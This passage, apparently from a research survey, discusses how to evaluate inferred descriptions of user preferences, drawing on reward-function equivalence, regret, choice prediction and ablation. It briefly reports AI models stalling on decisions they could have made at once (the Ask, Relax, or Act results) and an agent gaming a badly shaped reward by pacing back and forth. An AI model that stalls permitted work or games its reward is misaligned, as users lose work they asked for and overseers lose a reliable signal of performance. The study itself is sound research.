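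A description can also be right but barely resemble the reference. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used conversations involving counselling, emotional support and persuasion to test whether models could work out what a speaker believes, wants, intends, feels and knows, and how much they trust the other speaker. Leading models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 answered 93% to 99% of multiple-choice questions correctly. When models described the mental states in their own words, their descriptions had a BERTScore of only 0.31 to 0.44 against descriptions written by people.

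GPT-4o wrote the correct options in the multiple-choice test, and human verifiers checked them. These options also had a BERTScore of just 0.44 against the human descriptions, so a correct answer can score that low. But some of the low scores probably reflect more than differences in wording, because a model judge found that the models' descriptions tended to be less specific than the human ones.

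BERTScore was more useful for comparing models than for judging whether a description was right. Across the 13 models with both results, average BERTScore and average multiple-choice accuracy correlated at about 0.75, similar to the 0.764 that Kim and colleagues found on CUPID. Without the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation falls to 0.57.

The multiple-choice questions test recognition, and *DialToM* has a separate test of whether models can use what they recognise. In this test, a model reads a description of someone's mental state, without the conversation, and chooses which of four continuations fits. GPT-5 was right 15% to 17% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% to 87% of the time. Yadav and colleagues found no significant linear correlation across models between accuracy on the two tests.

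## Why different wordings can produce the same behaviour

An assistant can act the same way on different instructions. In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give the example of "use hashtags for emphasis" and "write in the style of a tweet", which have no words in common but could produce much the same summary. They therefore relied mainly on action quality, and encouraged other researchers to look for measures that capture preference intent, meaning what a description should make the assistant do, whatever its wording.

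### Behavioural equivalence

Two descriptions, f and g, are behaviourally equivalent for an assistant and a set of tasks X if the assistant acts alike under both on every task in X. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so "alike" has to refer to the probabilities of its outputs:

P(y | x, f) = P(y | x, g) for every task x in X and every output y

A looser version requires only that the outputs be equally good for the user:

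E[score(y, f*) | x, f] = E[score(y, f*) | x, g] for every task x in X

Here E is the average over repeated drafts, and the score is a measure of action quality such as PPCM. Suppose the true preference is "use a haiku". "Use a haiku about the taste" and "use a haiku about the history" lead to different poems about hot dogs, so they fail the strict test, but either poem satisfies the user, so they pass the looser one.

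In these definitions, "assistant" includes both the model and the rest of the prompt. For example, PLUME's prompt includes an instruction to "heavily emphasize" whatever preferences the model is given. With that instruction, "use emojis" and "use plenty of emojis" may lead to the same email, while with a more neutral prompt they might lead to different ones.

Exact equality is rare, so it helps to have a distance. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, measure how far apart two prompts are by drawing outputs under one and checking how probable they are under the other:

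distance(p*, p) = average of [log P(y | p*) − log P(y | p)], over outputs y drawn under p*

The distance is zero if the two prompts give every output the same probability. It grows as the outputs typical of p* become less likely under p. One of their original prompts was "Describe the star formation process." From 100 of the resulting outputs, GPT-4 reconstructed the prompt as "What leads to the creation of new stars?" Its distance from the original was 16.3, even though the two sound similar. A search algorithm found a string of broken words in a mixture of alphabets that was only 4.4 away.

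The comparison favours the garbled string because the algorithm searched for text that made those same outputs likely. The distance also counts every change in phrasing, including those no user would care about. Still, the example shows that a readable near-paraphrase can be further from the original in behaviour than an unreadable string.

### A broad style and its parts

PROSE often described a style by listing its features. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues matched the items it inferred with the closest component of the true preference. Some of the matches, slightly shortened, were:

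| True component | What PROSE inferred |
|---|---|
| write in the style of a children's book | a whimsical, playful narrative style with childlike imagery; a hopeful, informal tone; a closing lesson about support and teamwork |
| write in the style of a tweet | strategic emojis; informal and playful language; hashtags that sum up the themes |
| include a simile | simple, metaphorical language for emotional passages |

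None of these items is identical to a true component, so set overlap would be zero. They still work as substitutes because a broad style implies narrower features. A model trained on many children's books will probably add a playful tone and a moral when the prompt mentions only the genre. If the prompt lists the tone and the moral instead, the result will look a lot like a children's book.

The features listed for tweets imply the tweet style less strongly than the style implies the features, because the list doesn't limit the length of the text. This matters little in PLUME, where every request already asks for a "short" summary or email. For a ten-page report, the list might produce ten pages with hashtags, while "write in the style of a tweet" would push the model to shorten the report drastically. Even inferring the features from the style depends on the model, since many real tweets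 contain no hashtags.

PROSE's results suggest that a list of features is usually an imperfect substitute for an overall structure. The assistant given the user's earlier texts instead of a description did best for users who strongly preferred a particular structure, such as a tweet or a screenplay. PROSE did best where tone mattered more, as with "be sharply critical". After reading the logs, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues concluded that the models were worse at inferring an overall structure and tended to replace it with several relevant but imperfect items.

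PROSE sometimes did name the style. In published examples of its five rounds of revision, the description for one user mentioned a podcast by the second round, and another mentioned a radio broadcast by the fourth. The description for a user who wanted tweets ended up listing one or two hashtags, a few emojis and "&" for brevity, but never mentioned tweets. Naming the style would raise a text similarity score a lot, but it could improve the writing much less if the description already listed most of the style's features.

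### Words that change nothing

Some words in a preference describe what the model does anyway. One of PRELUDE's email preferences is "casual tone, positive, clear, call to action", and a modern assistant tries to write clearly even when the prompt doesn't mention clarity. An inferred preference that omitted only "clear" would have a set overlap of 3/4 but probably lead to the same email.

In *PREDICT*, the no-preference baseline, an assistant given no description of the user's preferences, averaged a PPCM of 0.89 on PRELUDE's emails but −1.07 on PLUME's. So much of what PRELUDE's users want from an email is what GPT-4o writes by default.

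But "clear" can start to matter when the rest of the description changes. If a user also wants archaic language, an assistant given a description without "clear" might write something nearly unreadable. Two descriptions that are equivalent by themselves may stop being equivalent when the same component is added to both, so an evaluator can't safely test components one at a time and delete every one that seems to have no effect.

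Other words have no definite effect. "Skillful foreshadowing" is part of PRELUDE's preference for summaries of research papers, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues list it as a component that barely affects the text because its meaning is unclear. Foreshadowing prepares the reader for a later turn in a story, and it is hard to say what would count as foreshadowing in a five-sentence summary of an experiment. The assistant may write the same summary with or without the phrase. A judge still has to rate the summary for foreshadowing, and the rating may depend mostly on how the judge interprets the word. If a developer upgraded to a model that writes better, that model might find a way to act on the phrase, and the phrase would then change the summaries.

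Other words would change the output, but only on tasks the assistant hasn't had. For example, PROSE inferred "include metric prefixes explicitly" from one text, but this makes no difference to a summary without measurements. If PROSE hadn't pruned the item, it would have seemed harmless in tests on such summaries, and the assistant might later have followed it in a summary where the user didn't want it.

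### Small changes that matter

A single word can also make a correct component of an inferred preference wrong. One PLUME user likes rhetorical questions. PROSE inferred "use rhetorical questions sparingly", then deleted the whole component because the user's texts contained too many questions to fit "sparingly". The component would have been correct without that word. The description also included "use direct questions", so the assistant may still have asked some questions.

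PROSE's prompt for revising a description includes an instruction not to "qualify, dilute, or soften existing preferences", but the model sometimes did so anyway. In the revisions for the user who wanted tweets, "use rhetorical questions" became "use rhetorical questions strategically", and a later version specified fewer emojis. These edits barely change a text-similarity score, but they could noticeably change how many questions and emojis appear.

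The order of the preferences in a description can matter even if every word stays the same. While developing PROSE, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues sorted the preference components by length before the model merged them into one description. Performance was 11% lower on average than when they kept the model's original order. They take this as a sign that a description works best in the model's "own words". The new order may also have changed the wording of the merged description, so order alone may not explain the whole drop.

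A cleaner test comes from Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*. They gave models tasks with seven constraints each, such as a required language, a word limit or a ban on commas, and rearranged the constraints without rewording them. A script checked which ones each answer satisfied. To describe an ordering, Zeng and colleagues compared it with the one that runs from hardest to easiest:

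index = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The index is 1 if the constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 if they run from easiest to hardest. If three constraints come in the order hardest, easiest, middle, two of the three pairs have the harder constraint first and one doesn't, so the index is 1/3.

The small model Llama-3-8B satisfied 53.3% of the constraints when the easiest came first and 61.0% when the hardest came first. The share of answers that satisfied all seven constraints rose from 2.0% to 3.5%. The order could have a much larger effect on single constraints. Compliance with the required language rose from 28% to 67%, while compliance with content constraints fell from 81% to 75%.

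Order mattered more when the user stated the task first and then added constraints one message at a time, much as a real user's preferences build up through corrections. In this setting, two Llama models did about 25% better with the hardest constraints first. However, Zeng and colleagues tested models that are now old, and they used constraints that a script can check, such as a word limit, rather than qualities like a playful tone. The effect on a current assistant's writing style could be smaller.

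Set overlap ignores order altogether, so it gives every arrangement of the correct components a perfect score.

### A worked example from a game

In PICK UP, the grid game in *PREDICT*, it is possible to work out exactly how the agent will act on each description of the user's preferences. The agent collects coloured shapes on its way across a five-by-five grid to a goal. An object earns a point for each attribute (colour or shape) that the user likes and loses one for each that the user dislikes. A language model infers the user's preferences, but a route-finding algorithm moves the agent, collecting every object that scores above zero under the inferred preferences and avoiding every object that scores below zero.

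In one published example, the user likes yellow and circles, and dislikes red and squares. Consider two guesses at this preference:

- Guess A is "likes yellow, dislikes red". Both items are correct, so its set overlap with the four true ones is 2/4, or 0.5.
- Guess B is "likes triangles, likes blue, dislikes red". Only the last item is correct, so its overlap is 1/6, or 0.17.

The first layout in this table comes from the published example, and the second is invented. The calculation assumes that the agent leaves neutral objects alone.

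| Layout | Object | Worth to the user | Guess A | Guess B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red pentagon | −1 | leaves | leaves |
| 1 | red square | −2 | leaves | leaves |
| 1 | yellow triangle | +1 | takes | takes |
| 1 | blue circle | +1 | leaves | takes |
| 1 | green pentagon | 0 | leaves | leaves |
| | **Total for layout 1** | | **1** | **2** |
| 2 | blue square | −1 | leaves | takes |
| 2 | red triangle | −1 | leaves | leaves |
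| 2 | yellow pentagon | +1 | takes | leaves |
| 2 | green circle | +1 | leaves | leaves |
| | **Total for layout 2** | | **1** | **−1** |

An agent with the true preference would earn 2 in either layout. In the first, an agent following guess B takes the same objects, so B and the true preference are behaviourally equivalent there. B's set-overlap score is nevertheless far below A's, even though an agent following A earns half as much as one following B.

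B succeeds in the first layout because the only yellow object is also the only triangle, and the only blue object is also the only circle. An agent that likes triangles and blue therefore makes no mistakes there. These pairings don't hold in the second layout, where B passes two objects the user likes and fetches one the user dislikes. Testing B on the first layout alone would not have revealed this error.

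Set overlap was a poor guide to performance in the first layout, but it is a reasonable guide across all the objects an agent might meet. Suppose the grid holds one object for each of the 16 combinations of the four colours and four shapes above. The true preference then earns 6 points, guess A earns 4 and guess B earns 1, which matches the ranking by overlap.

The coincidences also make B an easy mistake. Someone who watches the user collect a yellow triangle and a blue circle can't tell which attribute of each object attracted the user. In the published example, the user also picked up the green pentagon, which is worth nothing, because users collect neutral objects that lie on their route. The language model reads only a list of objects, without their positions, so it could easily conclude that the user likes green. To allow for this, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had PREDICT check a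 preference against at least three of the user's games before discarding it, compared with two texts in the writing tasks.

In the actual experiment, ten users played on random layouts of seven objects. The oracle earned 2.06 points per game. The agent with no preferences earned −0.07, roughly what an agent would be expected to earn by picking up only what is in its way. The full version of PREDICT earned 1.40, with an average overlap of 0.49. These averages cover many layouts, so a guess that relied on a coincidence, like B, would have lost points in some of them.

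### Different rewards, same best behaviour

Researchers in reinforcement learning faced a similar problem much earlier. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function defines the agent's goal by assigning a number to each step the agent takes. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward in the long run. If an algorithm infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, an evaluator has to decide how close the inferred function is to the true one.

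Different reward functions can have the same optimal policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a large family of them. Starting from a reward function R, a designer can create another, R′, as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In this formula, s is the agent's current state, a is its action and s′ is the next state. The multiplier λ can be any positive number, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number.

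Suppose the agent is in a maze and Φ is minus the number of steps to the exit. Ignoring the discount, the agent gains a point for each step towards the exit and loses one for each step away. Every route from the same starting point to the exit has the same total bonus, because each step away cancels a step towards the exit, so the best route doesn't change. If the designer rewarded steps forward without penalising steps back, the agent could pace back and forth and collect points forever. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs to bonuses that don't fit the formula. They also proved that any other kind of change can alter the optimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

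Comparing the numbers in two reward functions is about as unreliable as comparing the words in two descriptions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that R and 1,000 × R rank all policies identically, although their values may be far apart. In contrast, 0.001 × R and −0.001 × R have nearly the same values but rank policies in opposite orders, just as "use emojis" and "use no emojis" have similar wording but ask for opposite behaviour.

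*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance called EPIC that ignores differences that don't change which behaviour is best. EPIC first adjusts each reward function to cancel any potential term, then calculates the correlation ρ between the adjusted functions over a sample of steps, which removes the effect of scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so it is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exact opposites. For example, in a three-by-three grid, a reward function that gives reward only at the goal looks different from one that rewards progress towards it, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.

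EPIC can also distinguish reward functions that a single test would confuse. In another pair from the same grid, both functions make the same route optimal as long as every move succeeds, so an evaluator who only watched agents on a dry floor might conclude that the two were the same. When the floor is slippery, the best route under one of them is a detour that loses one point but avoids the risk of falling off a cliff and losing four. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27.

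The choice of steps to sample still matters. Gleave and colleagues designed a bad reward function that matches the true one except near a "mirage", where it gives more reward than at the real goal. When they sampled steps from an expert heading straight for the goal, the distance between the two functions was 0.00005. Adding random wandering to the sample raised the distance to 0.397. An agent trained on the bad function averaged −30.4 points when scored by the true reward function, while one trained on the true function averaged −5.2. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any test that treats the reward function as a black box predicts behaviour only for the kinds of steps it covers.

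They also describe an agent that should prefer A to B and B to C, but has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. It goes to A and looks perfectly trained. If A becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the worst option.

Researchers disagree about which environments a distance between reward functions should cover. EPIC treats two reward functions as equivalent only if they have the same optimal policies however the environment responds to the agent's actions. Skalse and colleagues instead consider one known environment and treat two reward functions as equivalent if they rank all policies there in the same order. They argue that EPIC does not guarantee any limit on how much an agent could lose by following the wrong reward function. But using their own distances requires knowing how the environment works, which a developer may not know before release. Evaluators of preference descriptions face a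 similar choice when they decide which tasks to include in X.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited data may fit several reward functions, and that the right choice depends on how the developer will use the result. If all of the functions lead to the same outcome in the intended application, the ambiguity is harmless and the developer may not need to find the one true function.

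A difference between two reward functions that doesn't affect behaviour in one environment can affect it in another. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss. One reward function gives 2 for heads and 0 for tails, while another gives 1 either way. With a fair coin, both average 1, so the agent's best choice is the same under both. If the coin in the next environment lands heads 90% of the time, the averages are 1.8 and 1, and the best choice may differ. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version of this. If such functions fit the training data equally well, the learned one may assign any value to an action in a new environment where the action's outcomes have different probabilities.

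### Where the comparison with text fails

For reward functions, mathematicians can list the changes that preserve the ranking of policies in a given environment and prove that the list is complete. Nobody has a comparable list for changes in English wording. Replacing "brief" with "short" in a preference probably doesn't change the assistant's behaviour, but the only way to be sure is to run the assistant with each wording and compare what it does.

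Some changes that are harmless in a reward function matter in a written preference. Doubling every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, but changing "brief" to "extremely brief" may cut a summary in half. The terms of a reward function can be added in any order, whereas PROSE's performance fell 11% after its components were rearranged.

The reward function and the environment determine which policy is optimal, regardless of which agent carries it out. A preference description, by contrast, affects behaviour only through the model that interprets it, and different models may interpret it differently. PICK UP avoids this problem because its vocabulary is fixed and an algorithm chooses the route. It is therefore useful for studying how layouts hide errors, but not for studying how a language model would respond to a paraphrase.

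An evaluator can use a formula to show that two reward functions are exactly equivalent, but an assistant's output varies randomly, so its behaviour has to be estimated from a limited number of drafts. If 20 emails written under each description get similar scores, the two descriptions could still produce slightly different behaviour, or very different behaviour in rare cases.

People also read these descriptions. Melamed and colleagues found a garbled prompt about stars that produces behaviour closer to the original prompt's than GPT-4's version does, but it would be useless in a file the user is supposed to check.

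## Testing a preference by what it changes

An evaluator can test a preference description by giving it to an assistant and comparing the output with what the assistant writes when given the true preference or a rival description, or with what the user chose.

In an invented example, a user's true preference, f*, is "keep paragraphs short". Two methods try to infer it from the user's edits to a few short posts. One infers description A, "start a new paragraph every two or three sentences", and the other infers description B, "keep it short". B is closer to f* in wording. For an 80-word post, the assistant writes much the same text whether it follows f*, A or B. For a ten-page report, it writes ten pages of short paragraphs under f* and A, but only two or three pages under B.

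The table gives invented results for several drafts of each text. Each percentage is the average difference in word count between two drafts, as a share of the longer draft's word count.

| | Short post | Long report |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two drafts under f* | 10% | 8% |
| Difference between f* and A | 11% | 10% |
| Difference between f* and B | 12% | 75% |
| Difference between A and B | 11% | 74% |
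| User's rating under f* (out of 10) | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| User's rating under A | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| User's rating under B | 8.9 | 3.0 |

### Substitution

In a substitution test, the assistant does the same unseen tasks with f in its prompt and with f*, and the evaluator measures how much the drafts differ. Two drafts would differ somewhat even if f and f* were identical, because the assistant's output varies from run to run. The evaluator therefore subtracts the average difference between two separate drafts under f*:

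excess(f) = E[d(y(f), y(f*))] − E[d(y(f*), y′(f*))]

Here y(f) is a draft under f, y(f*) and y′(f*) are two separate drafts under f*, d measures how much two drafts differ, and E is the average over drafts and tasks. On the short post, A's excess is 11 − 10 = 1 percentage point and B's is 12 − 10 = 2, so neither description changes the draft much. On the report, A's excess is 2 points and B's is 67.

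The result depends on d. Word count works here because A and B differ over length, but it would miss a change of tone. Edit distance is a poor choice for separately written drafts like these. A better d would compare a list of features, such as length, layout, tone and the facts included, though it would still miss anything not on the list.

Subtracting only the variation under f* can also hide a real difference between the descriptions' effects. Suppose half the drafts under f* have 100 words and half have 200, while every draft under f has 150. Two drafts under f* differ by 50 words on average, and a draft under f always differs from one under f* by 50 words, so the excess is zero. Subtracting the average of the variation under f (0) and under f* (50) instead gives an excess of 25 words, which reveals the difference.

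An obvious objection is that the assistant has to write 200 texts (five drafts of each of 20 tasks under both descriptions), while a judge can compare the two descriptions with one short prompt. The evaluator can reuse the 100 drafts written under f* to test other inferred preferences, so each later test needs only 100 new drafts.

### Regret

Substitution counts every difference in the chosen features, including ones the user wouldn't mind. Regret counts only what the user loses when the assistant follows f instead of f*:

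regret(f) = E[V(x, y(f*)) − V(x, y(f))]

V(x, y) is the value to the user of draft y for task x, which in the example is the user's rating. Both descriptions have a regret of 0.1 on the short post. On the report, A's regret is 0.3 and B's is 5.8. The normalised score also compares f with the oracle, but expresses the result relative to the no-preference baseline.

Average regret depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If 19 out of 20 tasks are posts, A's average regret is 0.11 and B's is 0.39 on a ten-point scale. B's average looks harmless even though, in one task out of 20, B gives the user a fraction of the report they wanted. Reporting regret separately for each kind of task, or for the worst kind, would reveal this failure.

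Calculating regret also requires V, which in a benchmark usually comes from a model judge. Any quality differences the judge overlooks will be missing from the regret. Regret can even be negative, if f happens to work better on the assistant than f* does.

Regret can also show whether a gap in a description matters. If the right action is the same whatever the missing preference is, leaving it out costs the user nothing. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, built an exact test of this from small decision problems. In one type, a group is choosing an apartment, and the stated preferences leave out one comparison between two options. A solver finds the acceptable choices under each way of filling the gap, then takes the ones they share:

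shared actions = ⋂ A(p), over every complete preference p that fits what is known

A(p) is the set of acceptable actions if the complete preference is p, and the shared set contains the actions that are acceptable under every preference that is still possible. If the same apartment is best under all of those preferences, it is in the shared set, and the assistant should choose it without asking. If the shared set is empty although each preference has an acceptable action, the assistant should ask about the missing comparison. In other problems, the group's objective is uncertain, or no option meets the constraints. When no option meets the constraints, the assistant should propose the smallest permitted change.

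The benchmark has 4,320 prompts. In half of them the assistant can act at once, and in the other half it needs to ask a question or change a constraint. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time, but 303 of its 321 errors were on tasks where it could have acted at once. Its error rate was 14% on those tasks and under 1% on the rest. Claude 5 Sonnet had a similar pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it could have acted at once.

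The prompt caused part of the problem. In a separate set of 540 matched pairs of tasks, GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right in 76.7% of pairs with the original prompt and in 98.3% when the prompt specified what an answer had to contain.

Set overlap is similarly flawed because it can penalise a missing component that would never change the right action. The exact test avoids this, but it works only because a solver can list every acceptable action. Nobody can list every acceptable email, so someone evaluating a writing assistant would have to fill in the missing component in several ways and compare samples of the resulting drafts.

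### Distinguishing contexts

The short posts in the example can't separate A from B, however many of them the evaluator collects. It is more efficient to look for a distinguishing context, a task in which the two descriptions lead to different actions. From a set of candidate tasks X, the evaluator picks

x = arg max over x in X of E[d(y(A), y(B))] − noise(x)

where noise(x) is the average difference between two drafts of task x under the same description. Drafts under A and B differ by 11% on the post, about as much as two drafts under f* do, and by 74% on the report, so the evaluator picks the report. This step doesn't require f*. The evaluator could then show the user one report written under each description, and a single choice would probably rule out B. A choice between two posts would reveal almost nothing.

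Research on text-to-SQL systems, which turn questions in ordinary language into database queries, offers a precedent. Comparing the text of a system's query with that of a correct one is too strict, because differently written queries can do the same thing. But a wrong query may happen to return the right answer, so running both queries on one database is too lenient. For example, if the correct query finds people aged 34 or over and the system's query finds people over 34, the results differ only if the database includes someone aged exactly 34.

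Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, chose databases that expose such mistakes:

1. For each correct query, they generated "neighbours" that each changed one thing, such as a number, a comparison sign or a dropped clause. There were 94 per query on average.
2. They generated 1,000 random databases, adding values from the correct query and values close to them.
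3. They kept a database only if it separated the correct query from a neighbour that no earlier database had separated.

This left an average of 42 databases per query. The 1,000 random databases separated the correct query from more than 99% of its neighbours, while the single database supplied with the original benchmark missed 5% of them. Across 21 text-to-SQL systems, checking results on the original database wrongly accepted 6.5% of queries on average, and 11.0% in the hardest category. Running the correct queries on the full test suites took 75.3 minutes on one processor, versus 1.2 minutes on the original databases.

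A preference description can also have neighbours, which are descriptions that differ from it slightly. The neighbours of "use emojis, keep paragraphs short" might include "keep paragraphs short", "use emojis sparingly, keep paragraphs short" and "use emojis, keep it short". An evaluator could collect tasks until each neighbour leads to a different draft from the true preference f* on at least one task, then test inferred preferences on those tasks.

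This would be harder than it was for SQL. A program can generate random databases from the types of their columns, but there is no similar method for generating writing tasks. A query also returns the same answer every time, whereas an evaluator of drafts has to decide how large a difference must be to count.

Tests built from the correct answer can also miss unusual errors. Zhong and colleagues point out that their test suites cover every part of the correct query but may not cover every part of the system's query. Likewise, if an inferred preference wrongly includes "write legal documents in French", tests built from f* will miss the mistake unless one of them involves a legal document. The evaluator should therefore generate neighbours of f as well. A search for disagreement can turn up tasks that no user would set, so the evaluator should also check that each task is realistic.

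### Choice prediction

Substitution and regret need f*, or at least the user's own valuation of each draft. A record of the user's past choices can take their place. The evaluator gives a model the description and two responses, one of which the user picked, and checks whether the model picks the same one:

accuracy(f) = (number of cases where the model, given f, picks the user's choice) / (number of cases)

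The test also needs a run without the description, because a model can often guess what people will like. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Inverse Constitutional AI* while trying to explain large sets of human choices. Their method prompts a language model for principles that would explain individual choices, such as "select the more polite output". It merges near-duplicates, tests how well each principle predicts the choices, and keeps the best predictors as a short list called a constitution. A model then uses the constitution to predict choices that weren't used to write it.

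On one dataset, GPT-4o already agreed with most of the human choices, so a constitution could hardly help. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every choice, which in effect created users who disagreed with the majority. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one based on 65 examples. Choice prediction is thus most informative about users with unusual tastes, because even a perfect description of typical tastes may not raise the score.

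A principle can also predict people's choices without explaining them. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, and that people may not have used any of the principles. On choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, the principle of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted the choice correctly 57.1% of the time. Few people would say they prefer such answers, and they may have wanted detail, which longer answers tend to contain. An assistant with this principle in its prompt might pad its answers, which users would probably dislike.

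Predictions can also be wrong when the description is correct. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) simulated users who valued either helpfulness or honesty. A small model trained to predict these users' choices was right only 69% of the time when given the true preference. An inferred preference that led to 65% accuracy would therefore be close to the ceiling for that test.

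A description can also lose information that the choices contained. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, found that written profiles predicted preferences much better than standard recommendation methods when there was little data on a user's past behaviour. But with a long record, the raw choices can be more useful. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, found that the model Qwen3-8B predicted film choices correctly 88.6% of the time from users' full histories and 75.8% from descriptions written by their best method. For choices about writing style, it was correct 42.3% of the time from histories and 86.3% from descriptions.

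### Training on the results

A test that runs automatically can also serve as a training signal. In *RLPF* (2024), one model summarises a user's past activities, and a second model with fixed parameters predicts the user's next activity from the summary. The first model receives a reward when the prediction is right, adjusted for summary length, so training doesn't require reference summaries.

Liu and colleagues use a graded reward in AlignXplore+, the successor to a 2025 method called AlignXplore:

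reward(f) = P(the model picks the user's choice | f, context)

A description that raises this probability from 0.6 to 0.9 earns a higher reward, even though the prediction was right both times. An early description also earns credit if later descriptions based on it predict well, which encourages the model to keep information useful for future updates.

Descriptions by AlignXplore+ averaged 75.1 on nine benchmarks, compared with 72.1 for those by Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from. Most of the gain came from the three benchmarks whose data AlignXplore+ was trained on, where the averages were 77.6 and 71.2. On the other six, they were 73.9 and 72.6.

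Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, reward a description for making the user's preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one:

gain(y) = log P(y | x, f) − log P(y | x)

reward(f) = log σ(β[gain(preferred) − gain(rejected)])

P is the probability that an assistant with fixed parameters gives response y to request x, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. If the description "use simple definitions" raises the log-probability of the preferred explanation by 3 and that of the rejected one by 1, the difference is 2. Because the formula subtracts the log-probability without a description, a description doesn't score higher for behavior the assistant would have shown anyway.

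Chen and colleagues tested POPI on explanations for readers at five levels of education. Before training, the model's descriptions of users' preferences averaged 536 tokens, and a judge told who the user was preferred the resulting explanations to unpersonalised ones 47% of the time. After training, the descriptions averaged 53 tokens, and the judge preferred the personalised explanations 64% of the time. Shorter descriptions alone didn't explain the gain, because explanations based on untrained descriptions of about 79 tokens were preferred only 48% of the time. For one user who needed explanations suitable for a child, the trained description included "child-centric language and simple definitions".

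In these experiments, accuracy at predicting choices also correlated with the quality of the assistant's writing, at 0.80 across 27 combinations of method and dataset. When calculated for each dataset from the published results, the correlation is 0.93 for reviews and 0.81 for explanations, but only about 0.34 for role-play. These three figures are rough because each rests on only nine methods. On role-play, one method predicted 66.6% of choices correctly but won only 28% of comparisons with unpersonalised text, while another predicted 66.8% and won 65%. These results are a warning against selecting a writing assistant by choice prediction alone.

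Nam and colleagues' method, PLUS, trains the model that writes the description together with the model that predicts choices. They argue that the quality of a description should be defined by how well it supports prediction, rather than by any fixed standard. On the users who valued helpfulness or honesty, the predictor was 59.3% accurate with descriptions by GPT-4o, even though it had been trained on them. With PLUS, accuracy was 69.9%, about the same as with the true preference.

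But if there are only two kinds of user, a description can succeed by including anything that tells them apart, even if it leaves out what they want. Testing on new preferences helps guard against this. Nam and colleagues trained PLUS on people who preferred to talk about cats or dogs, then tested it on people who preferred birds or rabbits. It was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for descriptions by an untrained model. Each figure had an uncertainty of about 10 points, so it is unclear whether training helped, but PLUS had evidently not just learned a code for "cat" and "dog".

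Results on real people were weaker. On conversations from PRISM, a dataset covering 75 countries, PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices, compared with 59.8% for a model that treats all users alike. PLUS did poorly on people whose data it hadn't been trained on.

### Removing one component

To find out which parts of a description matter, the evaluator can delete one component at a time and repeat any of these tests:

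effect(i) = Q(f) − Q(f without component i)

The effect of a component in a preference description is how much a score, Q, falls when that component is deleted. Q can be any score for which higher is better, such as accuracy in predicting choices. If deleting "use emojis" lowers accuracy from 70% to 62%, the component's effect is 8 points. A component with a negative effect, meaning that Q rises when it is deleted, is probably wrong. Testing a description with n components takes n + 1 runs, one with the full description and one with each component deleted.

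This test can miss a component's effect when another component overlaps with it. If a description contains both "use bullet points" and "use lists", deleting only one may change nothing. Deleting both would reveal their effect, but testing every combination of n components takes 2ⁿ runs, which is 1,024 for ten components.

Building a description up one principle at a time takes less computation. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) start with an empty list and repeatedly add whichever principle most improves the prediction of choices. A near-duplicate of a principle already on the list improves prediction little, so the method tends to leave it out. The method can also miss two principles that help only in combination.

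Duplicates sometimes have an effect, though. When Findeis and colleagues left near-duplicates in their constitutions, predictions improved on two datasets and got worse on two others. They suggest that repetition may help when a principle goes against the model's own tendencies.

Improving the principles in a preference description doesn't guarantee a much better description. Clifford and colleagues discarded weak principles early and had a model rewrite borderline ones, using examples where those principles had succeeded and failed. The resulting principles applied to more cases and were somewhat more accurate, but the complete lists predicted 65.5% of choices, up from 64.5%, a gain well within the margin of error.

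One reason is that a list doesn't specify what to do when its items conflict. Clifford and colleagues applied the same lists in two ways, by having a language model read the whole list and by taking a majority vote among the principles. The two methods led to the same choice only 73.4% of the time, or 78.4% with the improved principles. Deleting a component can therefore change how the model settles a conflict between the others, so the component's measured effect also depends on the rest of the list.

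Component removal also differs from the pruning step that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues use, which drops components that the user's own texts don't support. A component such as "Write clearly" could be supported by those texts and still have no effect on the assistant.

### Other assistants

A good result on one assistant may depend on how that assistant interprets the description. Evaluators can address this by repeating the test with other assistants and reporting the worst result as well as the average. Each new assistant also needs its own oracle run.

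One test by Findeis and colleagues shows that how well a constitution works depends on the model using it. They gave GPT-3.5 the constitutions that had worked for GPT-4o on reversed choices, and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. The best of these constitutions worked better on Claude models than on GPT-3.5, though not as well as on GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 therefore probably did poorly more because it has difficulty following unusual principles than because the constitutions were faulty.

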